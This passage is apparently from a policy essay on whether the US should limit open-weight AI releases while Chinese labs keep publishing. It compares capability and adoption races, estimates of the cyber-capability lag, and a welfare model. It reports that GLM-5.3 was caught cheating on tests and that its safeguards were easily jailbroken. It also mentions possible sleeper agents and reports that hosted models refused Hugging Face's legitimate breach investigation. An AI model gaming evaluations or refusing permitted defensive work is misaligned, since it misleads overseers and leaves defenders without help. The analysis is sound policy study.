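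There is much less evidence about the developers in Jakarta, São Paulo and Nairobi whom R Street had in mind. They may be more sensitive to price than American companies, and American rules on government purchasing don't apply to them. Both are reasons to expect a high substitution share. But the Ramp figures and the House inquiry concern American businesses, and OpenRouter's worldwide total doesn't show what these developers would have used if an American model had been available.

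## Which race open weights matter for

According to premise 5, China gains something that matters if a limit on American releases sends users to Chinese weights. Advocates usually describe this gain as winning "the AI race", but they use the phrase for two different races. In the capability race, countries compete to build the most capable system, even if nobody outside one laboratory may use it. In the adoption race, they compete to supply the models that the rest of the world uses and builds on. Open weights count directly in the adoption race but only indirectly in the capability race, whose leaders keep their weights private.

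### Putting capability first

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) divides the contest between the United States and China into four fronts: how capable each country's models are, how widely its economy and government use AI, how much of the world uses its technology, and how well its politics withstand the disruption. Anthropic ranks capability first, because a government that gets a powerful system early can use it before others have defenses. If a Chinese laboratory had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese state could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

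In a July statement for Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his main fear was authoritarian governments building more powerful AI than the United States. He considers it "irrelevant" to that fear whether the models are open or whether American businesses use them. The most dangerous model might be one that a laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese military and security services, and it would not appear in download statistics.

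On this view, computing power matters most. Anthropic concedes that Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers, but it cites an estimate that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. A laboratory with more chips can also run more experiments and find better algorithms, so its advantage may grow. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Both policies would benefit Anthropic by holding back its competitors.

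*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes the assumption that an early lead lasts. The United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion, yet the gap between their best models shrank. This is good evidence against a permanent lead, but Anthropic's argument requires only that a lead of a year or two be decisive.

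Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, doubts even that. In ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he draws on his research into more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change economies and armies. He thinks a country's success depends on how thoroughly its own organizations learn to use a technology, and that China is weak at this. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. Ding accepts that AI capable of improving itself might spread faster, but his evidence that organizations would still adapt slowly is thin. He cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers let AI write all their code and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up after it.

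Ding's measure complicates the China argument. When Harvey builds a legal product on Kimi K3, a Chinese model gains an American user, so the United States loses ground in the adoption race. But an American company also gets better at using AI, which Ding would count as a gain.

### Putting adoption first

The Trump administration made the official case for adoption in its July 2025 *AI Action Plan*. The White House wrote that open models "could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research worldwide" and therefore have "geostrategic value". It reasoned that businesses, governments and academics who can't rely on closed models will build on somebody's open ones, and it wanted those models to be American and "founded on American values".

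The claim concerns only "some areas", and the passage doesn't explain how a standard would turn into power. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reports that the administration took this position even though some of its members worried about the capability race, because China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.

Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), who work at a16z, argue in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the next phase of competition will depend partly on "who builds the best platform for building models". If the "default layer" of AI development moves abroad, they expect the United States to lose long-term influence over the infrastructure and values of AI systems. Just Security adds that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model, that many cannot afford to depend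 on closed ones, and that they will adapt open models to their own languages and laws.

R Street draws a parallel with the history of software, in which America became the leader by building on open systems such as Linux. Linux runs more than 96 percent of the top million web servers and all of the 500 fastest supercomputers.

Linux is a strange example of national advantage, though. Linus Torvalds began it in Finland, programmers in many countries wrote it, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences used it in the early 2000s to try to replace Microsoft Windows. American companies made a great deal of money by selling the computers, cloud services and support that went with Linux, and they didn't need it to be American to do so.

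### One limit, two costs

A law that forbids American companies to publish the weights of any model above a certain size would do little to slow the United States in the capability race, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could still train their best models and sell access to them.

Restricting open weights could seriously hurt the United States in the adoption race. A company that wanted to download and adapt a large, recent model would have no new American one to choose. The better the withheld models were, the more users the United States would lose.

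The two races can require opposite policies. If Anthropic had published the weights of Mythos Preview in April 2026, developers everywhere would have had an American open model that no Chinese release could match. That would have greatly helped the United States in the adoption race, but it would have badly hurt the country in the capability race, because every Chinese laboratory would have had the model too. Chip controls produce a similar conflict. They slow the training of Chinese models, but Ding warns that they may also push China to make its own advanced chips and reorganize supply chains so that future controls have less effect.

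### Arguments that switch races

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, told Rogin and Frankel that closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI were "not going to be sufficient to lead in the AI race". Without American leadership in open source, he said, China might become "the world's AI producer". The best American closed models were still ahead of Kimi K3 at the time, so they were sufficient to lead in capability. His conclusion makes sense only if leading means supplying the world's AI.

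Just Security's argument changes in the same way. It begins with export controls, which it says can no longer "determine who leads in artificial intelligence", and then says the real question is whether the United States will remain the central platform for AI. Its main evidence is how often people downloaded and adapted Chinese models. This is relevant to that question, but it can't show whether a chip shortage keeps China from building the most capable model. R Street likewise moves from claiming that Chinese models have nearly caught up in ability to claiming that restrictions will drive users to them.

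In a16z's 2024 letter against SB 1047, Ramaswamy warned that Chinese companies were catching up to the most advanced American models. Writing with Perault in 2026, he acknowledged that American closed systems may lead the world and worried about open source instead. Updating an argument when the facts change is reasonable, but the harm he now describes differs from the one he said SB 1047 would cause.

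People who put capability first also mix the two races. In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that China could make up for less intelligent models by using AI more effectively at home and spreading cheap AI abroad. If so, foreign use of Chinese models can affect which country ends up more powerful. Amodei could answer that the danger is what China's own army and industry do with AI, which does not depend on whether American startups use Qwen.

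Someone can legitimately appeal to both races in one argument if they explain how one affects the other. Adoption might improve a country's models by bringing in data or money, or it might give the country power directly, through standards or influence over what people read. For the argument to hold, whichever route it relies on has to work even though anyone can host, alter and replace the weights.

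### Feedback from users

*Two Loops*, a staff paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how adoption could improve China's models. In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese laboratories publish cheap models, other developers adapt them and share the results, and the laboratories use those results to make better models, which attract more developers.

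The second loop runs through the physical economy. Chinese factories, warehouses and robot makers adapt small open models to particular jobs, such as spotting defects on a production line. Their machines then record data that is not available on the internet, and developers use it to improve the models. The Commission considers this loop the more durable of the two because small models need fewer of the advanced chips that American export controls restrict.

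Open weights make the digital loop less valuable to China. A programmer who downloads Qwen and runs it at home sends Alibaba nothing. If she publishes an improved version, both Alibaba and OpenAI can study it. One of the Commission's own examples is a version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained to reason, which Americans could also download. When Anysphere runs its modified Kimi model, it learns which suggestions programmers accept, while Moonshot sees only what Anysphere chooses to share. Chinese developers collect data from customers who use their hosted services, but every developer of a closed model does too.

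The physical loop still works when the model is public, because a factory can keep its data private. But the loop hardly depends on foreign adoption. A factory in Guangdong that adapts Qwen gets the same data whether developers in Nairobi use Qwen or Llama, and it could get similar data by adapting an American model. Restricting American weights would therefore do little to speed up this loop.

The evidence for the physical loop is also mostly about potential. The Commission describes a Guangdong factory where AI and high-definition cameras reduced equipment repair rates by 20 percent and saved more than $140,000 a year. These results don't show that the data improved anyone's next model. The Commission also reports that Tang Jie, a cofounder of Z.ai, called China's high-quality data "fragmented and scattered", and that Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data.

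Popular open models also help their developers raise money that they can spend on computing power. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their price doubled on the first day. Fundraising may be the clearest way open weights affect the capability race, though investors will keep funding a company only if they expect it to make money eventually.

### Money from hosting and chips

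*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), by an economist at the Bank of Italy, studies whether open weights earn money for their developer. It compares how share prices moved when DeepSeek released R1 and when Moonshot released Kimi K3. For each release, Taboga chose a window of a few days based on market commentary and calculated the change in closing prices from the first day to the last.

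| | R1, January 24–27, 2025 | K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |

The American market as a whole fell equally both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga argues that R1 was bad news for Nvidia because it appeared to show that developers could train and run a leading model with far fewer chips. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. K3, another good model at roughly the going price, brought no such surprise about costs. It threatened companies that had little to sell except a similar model. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish strong open models, but they have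 cloud services, phones or large customer bases that a rival model doesn't replace.

These figures do not prove that the releases caused the losses. Taboga did not adjust them for other news, and both windows fell during earnings season. The July window also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where trading may be light. Moonshot did not upload K3's weights until July 27, so investors were reacting to a hosted model and a promise of open weights.

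Even so, the pattern is evidence against treating "China" as a single competitor that profits whenever a Chinese model succeeds. Chinese companies had the largest losses in Taboga's comparison in July. The comparison excludes any gain by Moonshot, which was not publicly traded, but Moonshot's annual recurring revenue in June was only about $300 million.

Taboga argues that the weights are only one part of the service customers buy. They also pay for software that connects the model to their data, reliable computers to run it, and a company they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. When a business in Jakarta runs K3 on Amazon's computers, most of what it pays goes to Amazon. Moonshot wanted a share of that revenue, but the more it charges, the less its model differs from a closed one.

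Within days of K3's launch, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. A developer in that position can win many users while companies with more chips earn most of the income. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. On OpenRouter, the four leading American laboratories' share of traffic fell from 64 to 23 percent between January 2025 and July 2026. The number of tokens their closed models handled still grew almost fortyfold over that period, because total traffic grew even faster.

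The Commission is concerned about Chinese adoption but concedes that success with open models had not clearly given China a larger share of the market for applications, where much of the money is. It cites a RAND estimate that American models received 93 percent of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. That estimate is old for a fast-moving market, and website visits don't measure which models apps use behind the scenes.

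Hardware could be a stronger route to power, because data centers can't be copied the way model weights can. In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba data centers serve cheap Chinese models across much of the developing world, giving Beijing influence there. But if Huawei can make only a few percent as much computing power as Nvidia, it has little to export. The scenario assumes that China frees up Huawei chips by using American ones at home, some bought legally and others smuggled. It therefore depends more on chip policy than on who publishes weights, since the same Chinese models can run on Nvidia's chips.

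### Habits and standards

Developers who learn one model's quirks may be slow to switch to another. They write prompts, tests and software around the model they know, and a business that switches has to check that everything still works. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists such migration costs among the reasons people give for expecting early AI leads to last.

Llama is the best test so far of whether a lead in adoption lasts. In 2023 and 2024 it had the users, tools and reputation that advocates now attribute to Qwen. But Chinese models that shared its architecture could run on the same software, and many developers left Llama when better models appeared. If America's lead did not last through two years of competition, China's may not last either.

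Switching costs are probably higher for complete products than for weights. A company that has connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to its repositories, passwords and testing systems would have to rebuild those connections elsewhere. It may still switch if the savings are large enough. Taboga reports that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

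Scientists' use of Chinese open-weight models also depends heavily on one company. Dunivin attributes 83 percent of their selections of these models in 2026 to Qwen. Dunivin warns that researchers' practical choices can add up to a geopolitical change in the infrastructure of science, even if none of them cares about openness or China. That could matter if research groups share data and methods that work only with Qwen. The study shows which models scientists use but does not measure how hard it would be for them to switch to others.

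Advocates often say that widespread use of its models will let China set standards. The Commission warns that if Chinese models become the default starting point, China could shape the architecture, data formats and security of AI systems around the world. DeepSeek has already influenced other developers by popularizing large mixture-of-experts models and step-by-step reasoning. But American laboratories can use these methods without DeepSeek's permission, so this influence gave China prestige but no control.

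Formal standards would be different if governments or large buyers required them. Beijing is building institutions that might promote such rules. According to Commey, China's 2025 plan for global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities and technical help for developing countries, and a conference in July 2026 recorded an agreement to create a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. Popular Chinese models could make these efforts more persuasive. China would still need to persuade other governments, which could use Qwen without supporting China's proposals.

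A country that supplies a hosted service can also threaten to cut it off, as Washington showed when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. China gives up most of that leverage when its companies publish weights. Commey notes that Chinese rules on AI services include no power to recall copies held abroad. Beijing could stop future releases, but customers could take their existing software and look for another supplier.

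### Influence over content

Developers influence what a model says by choosing the text they train it on and the answers they reward. Chinese models may refuse to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors, or may give the government's version of events. If millions of people use products built on such a model, some of them will encounter that version without knowing where it came from.

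Users can change this if they notice it. The American search company Perplexity offered a version of R1 that it had trained further to remove censorship. But Perplexity knew what to look for and had the skill and money to fix it. A small company that adapts Qwen to answer customers' questions about refunds has little reason to check the model's answers about Taiwan, so any slant in the original will probably remain.

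Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and chips, told Rogin and Frankel that Chinese models could contain "sleeper agents", meaning harmful behavior that is hard to find because it appears only under certain conditions. He described sleeper agents as a potential danger, but said there was already evidence of propaganda.

Influence over content therefore survives open release better than the other routes do, because the right to alter a model protects only people who use that right well. This influence is still limited, because a developer can't secretly update a downloaded model to promote a new message, as the operator of a hosted service could. A good American open model would give users an alternative, which supports the adoption argument, but it would have to compete with the Chinese models on price and quality.

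### How to tell whether adoption lasts

The most useful evidence would come from users of Chinese models who have a good reason to switch. Meta's release of Muse Spark Open in October 2026 gives them one, at least if they are companies that find it as good as the Chinese models they use. If they switch within a few months, Chinese models were adopted mostly because they were the best free ones at the time. If they stay with an inferior Chinese model because switching would be too expensive, winning the adoption race brings a more lasting advantage.

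Researchers could also measure how much foreign customers of Chinese models pay Chinese companies for hosting, licenses and chips, and how much they pay Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. A rising Chinese share of that spending would be much better evidence of national advantage than another record number of downloads. To test for an advantage from feedback, researchers could check whether a Chinese laboratory improves its models with foreign users' data that its American competitors can't get.

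Showing political influence would require different evidence. Researchers could test whether adapted versions of Qwen still give the original's answers on censored subjects, and whether people who use them change their views. To show influence over standards, they could look for governments or industry bodies that adopted a Chinese proposal because their systems already depended on Chinese models. If those governments would have supported the proposal anyway, for trade or diplomatic reasons, the weights gave China little extra influence.

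## Whether an American limit reduces danger if China keeps releasing

A limit on open weights could lose the United States users and influence and still be worth having if it prevented serious misuse. Opponents answer with the futility claim, which rests on premise 6: if equally capable Chinese weights are available, withholding American ones prevents no misuse. A criminal who couldn't download the American model would download the Chinese one and do the same damage.

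Put that way, the claim is almost true by definition. The dispute is over how often equally capable Chinese weights are available, and how soon.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other models and tools. Commey takes the idea from Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that people should measure an open model's risk against its substitutes. A dangerous model can have no marginal risk because of a free Chinese model, but only if the Chinese model is at least as capable at the same dangerous task, as easy to get and use, and released at least as early.

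Whether a Chinese model can substitute for an American one depends on the task. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was good enough for Harvey to build a legal product on it. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it did much worse than the best models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, while the most cyber-capable models did so in 20 of the 41 cases on average. If an American company had published the weights of one of those models at the time, K3 would have been a substitute for it in legal work but not in building exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

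K3 is free to download but hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. A criminal without them could rent K3 from a hosting company, but the company could watch for abuse and close the account. An American model small enough to run on a laptop could therefore add some danger even if it were less capable than K3.

### What a few months' delay prevents

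Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January that would enable ten additional serious cyberattacks a month once anyone can download it. A Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model five months later. If the American developer publishes immediately, there are 240 additional attacks in two years. If it withholds the weights, the attacks start in June and there are 190. Withholding prevents 50 attacks, about a fifth of the total, and makes no difference once the Chinese model is out.

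Suppose an American model would enable ten attacks a month, and a Chinese model that enables just as many comes out five months later. Withholding the American model prevents 50 attacks, which is the monthly harm multiplied by the lag. If the Chinese model comes out on the same day, withholding prevents none. Withholding prevents more attacks if the Chinese model is less useful to attackers. If that model enables only eight attacks a month, withholding also prevents two a month for the remaining 19 months of a two-year period, which brings the total to 88.

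In this example, withholding the American model delays criminals' access to the capability but doesn't prevent it permanently, so the futility claim is false. How much withholding achieves depends mostly on how long China takes to release a comparable model.

### How far behind Chinese weights are

Several evaluators published estimates of the lag in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the United States, CAISI (2026) evaluated V4 Pro's general capability, then published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's researchers examined in September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Alexander Barry of the research group Epoch AI compared the same model with earlier closed ones in *Open-weight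 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General capability | Not named | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | General capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
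| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Building exploits | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months | Fasano and colleagues |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | Not named | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. It then looked for an earlier closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases. It also tested the models on simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

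The estimate of four to seven months has several weaknesses. AISI tested the models on only a few simulated, undefended networks. It made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It also warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match the large jump in cyber ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. It tested only cyber skills, so the estimate is weak evidence of how far Chinese models trail in biology.

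GLM-5.3 matched at least part of that jump. It built complete exploits for the same Chrome vulnerabilities in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). On a second, internal benchmark, it took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, none of which GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6 had solved. Mythos Preview appeared in April and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, which gives the lag of four to five months.

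Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and similar scores on one benchmark don't make two models equal. Barry's index puts GLM-5.3 somewhat further behind, at six to seven months. Other evaluators agree that it is unusually capable for an open model. CAISI found it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that the model's ability to write exploit code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular recorded some successful multistage attacks, but in separate tests it caught the model cheating to get correct answers (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If the model cheated elsewhere without anyone noticing, some of its scores are too high.

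By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 is about level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, at 84.5 percent against 83.8, but well behind at exploiting them, at 54.4 percent against 78 (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 exploit tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. So the lag also differs between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, and an attacker needs to do both.

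The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China concluded in November that nobody could still assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. But their main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had matched an American model from five months earlier, a lag barely shorter than the one AISI had already measured. The capabilities of a five-month-old model had changed more than the lag had. If the lag stays constant, publicly available models still become more dangerous each year, and each month of delay matters more.

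### A model of who is delayed

Commey's formula for how much a restriction still denies a group, e^(−λt), is part of a larger model of when withholding leaves society better off. It compares four policies for a developer's AI model: keeping it behind controlled access, giving it to selected defenders and publishing it later, publishing it with safeguards, or publishing it with few restrictions.

Three groups use the model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds it. Opportunistic attackers mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders include thousands of software maintainers, hospitals and companies, many of which have no better access than an amateur. Welfare under each policy is

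W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I

where b is the benefit people get from the model at time t, H is the harm and ρ is the rate at which future years count for less. I is a one-time cost, mainly because nobody can recall published weights. H has two parts. One is the harm from opportunistic misuse, and the other grows with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do.

The central condition is whether sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. If so, restriction gives adversaries an advantage, because on average they get the capability first. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, adversaries wait an average of 1.05 years and defenders 1.43. At the one-year mark, an immediate release adds 0.43 units of expected capability for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders, after allowing for how useful the model is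 to each group.

This does not make release the better policy. It also gives opportunistic attackers nearly the full capability, and the harm they do may outweigh what defenders gain. Commey calculated welfare for the illustrative baseline and then for 2,048 other combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.07 | 31.3% |
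| Publication with safeguards | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Publication with few restrictions | −1.96 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on which ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of the combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. Comparisons within the design are more informative: controlled access is best in 25.3 percent of cases in the quarter of the range where adversaries get substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9 percent in the quarter where they get them fastest. It is best in 2.5 percent of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2 percent in the highest. How much harm amateurs would do therefore affects the result more than how quickly a state could find another model.

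The model treats each group's search for a substitute as independent, but a Chinese open-weight release reaches everyone on the same day. It also holds opportunistic misuse under controlled access at 4 percent of its level under unrestricted publication, indefinitely. This assumes that no Chinese release ever gives amateurs the withheld capability, while the futility claim is that one will. If the model included such a release, withholding would reduce opportunistic misuse only until the release came out.

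Commey does consider an adversary that already has a substitute. If a state has one, safeguarded publication is better than control when

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent with the published model, Δm is the additional opportunistic misuse, Δb is any other benefit and ΔI is the additional one-time cost. Suppose the substitute is an equally good Chinese model that anyone can download. Amateurs and defenders already have it, so Δm and Δh are both close to zero. If withholding the American model is futile for this reason, publishing it also does little for defense, and the remaining reasons to publish are benefits such as competition and lower prices.

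### What defenders can do with the months

Supporters of withholding say a delay of a few months is valuable because defenders can use it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these organizations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

A vulnerability remains dangerous until someone has written, tested and installed a fix. In July 2026, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to check vulnerabilities found with the help of AI and report them to the organizations that need to know. The announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repaired the flaws.

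In the earlier example, suppose defenders with access to the model need five months of work to reduce the attacks from ten a month to four. If the developer publishes in January, there are 50 attacks while they work and 76 in the following 19 months, for a total of 126. If it gives the model only to defenders until the Chinese release in June, they finish in time and there are 76 attacks, 50 fewer than if it publishes in January. If it withholds the model from everyone, defenders can't start until June and there are 106 attacks, only 20 fewer.

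Commey estimates the chance that a typical selected defender has its protection in place before the weights become public and before adversaries find another route. It is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years and μ is the rate at which defenders finish. With Commey's baseline μ of 2.5, which means an average of almost five months, the chance is 68 percent for a head start of ten months, 55 percent for five and 50 percent for four. These inputs are also guesses, but they show that a shorter lag reduces the value of withholding without destroying it.

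Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By Commey's figures, a two-week head start gives a defender a 9 percent chance of finishing in time. Z.ai also published a ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities it had found in 269 open-source projects, so some defensive work had begun before the release. The delay shows that a Chinese developer will hold back weights for safety reasons, at least briefly.

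A delay of months probably helps less where defenses take longer to build. A company can install a software update in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than any lag in the table.

### The developer in front

Attackers will use the best model they can get, so a release mainly adds danger when it is better than everything already public. Withholding therefore matters more for the leading developer than for others. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview's weights in April 2026, attackers would have had its abilities four to five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. A leading developer that withholds each new model keeps attackers a few months behind the frontier for as long as public models lag behind its own.

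Publishing the leading American model's weights could also shorten the lag by letting Chinese laboratories build on them. Both points support a narrow limit on frontier weights, with a threshold that rises as Chinese releases improve. They give little reason to restrict an American model that is weaker than GLM-5.3 at every dangerous task.

A rising threshold, however, can allow many small increases in danger to add up to a large one. Suppose American and Chinese developers take turns publishing models, each slightly more dangerous than the last. Each developer can correctly say that its own release adds little to what is already available, but after ten releases the public has a much more dangerous model. Z.ai could excuse its releases by pointing to American ones, and American developers could do the same with Z.ai's. Comparing each release only with the previous one misses the total increase,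 for which all of the developers are partly responsible.

### Whether other people's releases are an excuse

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), the philosopher and technology policy scholar Mark MacCarthy objects more directly to the futility claim, comparing it to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns and many other harmful things even though criminals break the law, and he thinks the bans still do good. He wants open and closed models to go through the same risk review, a view close to Amodei's, and the government to ban any model that fails.

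Unlike a gun, though, a file is very easy to copy. MacCarthy answers that most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. This is a good answer for a model that needs 64 accelerators, but a weaker one for a model that people can pass around privately and run on a laptop.

The ban he describes would also cover dangerous Chinese models, so his argument doesn't defend a limit on American weights alone. He concedes that American law can't easily reach servers and customers abroad, so he relies on cooperation with China there, which he thinks is feasible on narrow, technical risks. He adds that Washington would have more leverage in such talks if Chinese developers had to pass American safety reviews to sell in the United States. If China agreed to limits of its own, premise 6 would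 begin to fail. The futility claim leaves out the possibility that China could change what it releases.

The objection also has a moral version. A shopkeeper who sells a weapon to a man he knows to be dangerous can't excuse himself by saying that the shop next door would have sold it. But that he is to blame doesn't mean that refusing would have saved anyone. A legislature choosing a rule for its effects still has to consider what the buyer would have done if refused.

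### Defenders who need open weights

Opponents of limits say that withholding weights hurts defenders, and their best example is Hugging Face's response to its breach in July 2026. The company first tried to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events using leading models through commercial APIs. According to Commey, the models refused requests that contained real attack commands and exploit code, apparently because their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack. Hugging Face then finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence from reaching any outside AI company.

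The refusals came at a bad time, because an investigator has to find out quickly which passwords the intruder took. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that security teams may also have logs and vulnerability reports that they can't send outside their organization. So defenders do need a model they can run themselves.

The Hugging Face case doesn't show that American developers have to publish their best weights. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, so a limit on American releases would not have stopped it. Opponents of limits can't easily argue both that attackers will always have an adequate Chinese substitute and that defenders will have nothing. They can argue that some defenders, such as federal agencies with strict purchasing rules, can't use Chinese software. An American open-weight model would give those defenders a capability that attackers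 already have.

There are also ways to help investigators without publishing a model's weights. Hugging Face recommended that companies keep the safeguards on hosted models and prepare a self-hosted model for work the hosted ones refuse. Commey suggests that the self-hosted model need not be public, and that providers could offer identified investigators an emergency mode and keep records of what they do. Nobody has published how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work or how long exceptions take. If refusals are common and exceptions are slow, the case for open weights is stronger than one incident can show.

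### Whether American weights would be safer

Another argument for American releases, which Hedlin makes, is that they would be safer than the Chinese weights people would use instead.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese models' safeguards are weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, and none of these techniques worked against Claude. AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting exploits. CAISI called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security mixed. The model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models but held up better than other Chinese open models.

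Most of these comparisons are with closed American models, but the relevant comparison is between American and Chinese open-weight models. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained it for harmful purposes to see what a malicious user could make of it, and Meta did additional safety work on Muse Spark Open. These are good practices, but there seems to be no published test comparing how much misuse recent American open models prevent with how much Chinese ones of similar ability do.

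Even a clear American advantage in safeguards would do little against determined attackers, who can remove the safeguards or use another model. Better safeguards help most with people who misuse a model they already have access to, such as a customer who tries to get dangerous instructions from an ordinary chatbot. Commey's baseline uses two figures that nobody has measured. It assumes that default safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make the model 13 percent less useful to defenders.

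A developer can still reduce the danger from a model before release, for example by testing what it can do without its safeguards and withholding it if the results are alarming. This supports pre-release testing, which many opponents of limits resist. An American model that passed such a test might attract users who would otherwise have built their products on one tested less carefully. Its safety advantage would then depend on the testing requirement that opponents said would drive users to Chinese models.

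### Whether the fear of misuse is overstated

Some opponents doubt there is much misuse to prevent. If they are right, a limit is pointless whether or not China keeps releasing models, so this objection is separate from the futility claim.

This argument has become harder to sustain for cyberattacks. Epoch AI examined whether people had exaggerated the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found that Mythos Preview was a major advance. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, by giving it public information about two known flaws. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit after working for eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Kumari reports that this cost $20.40.

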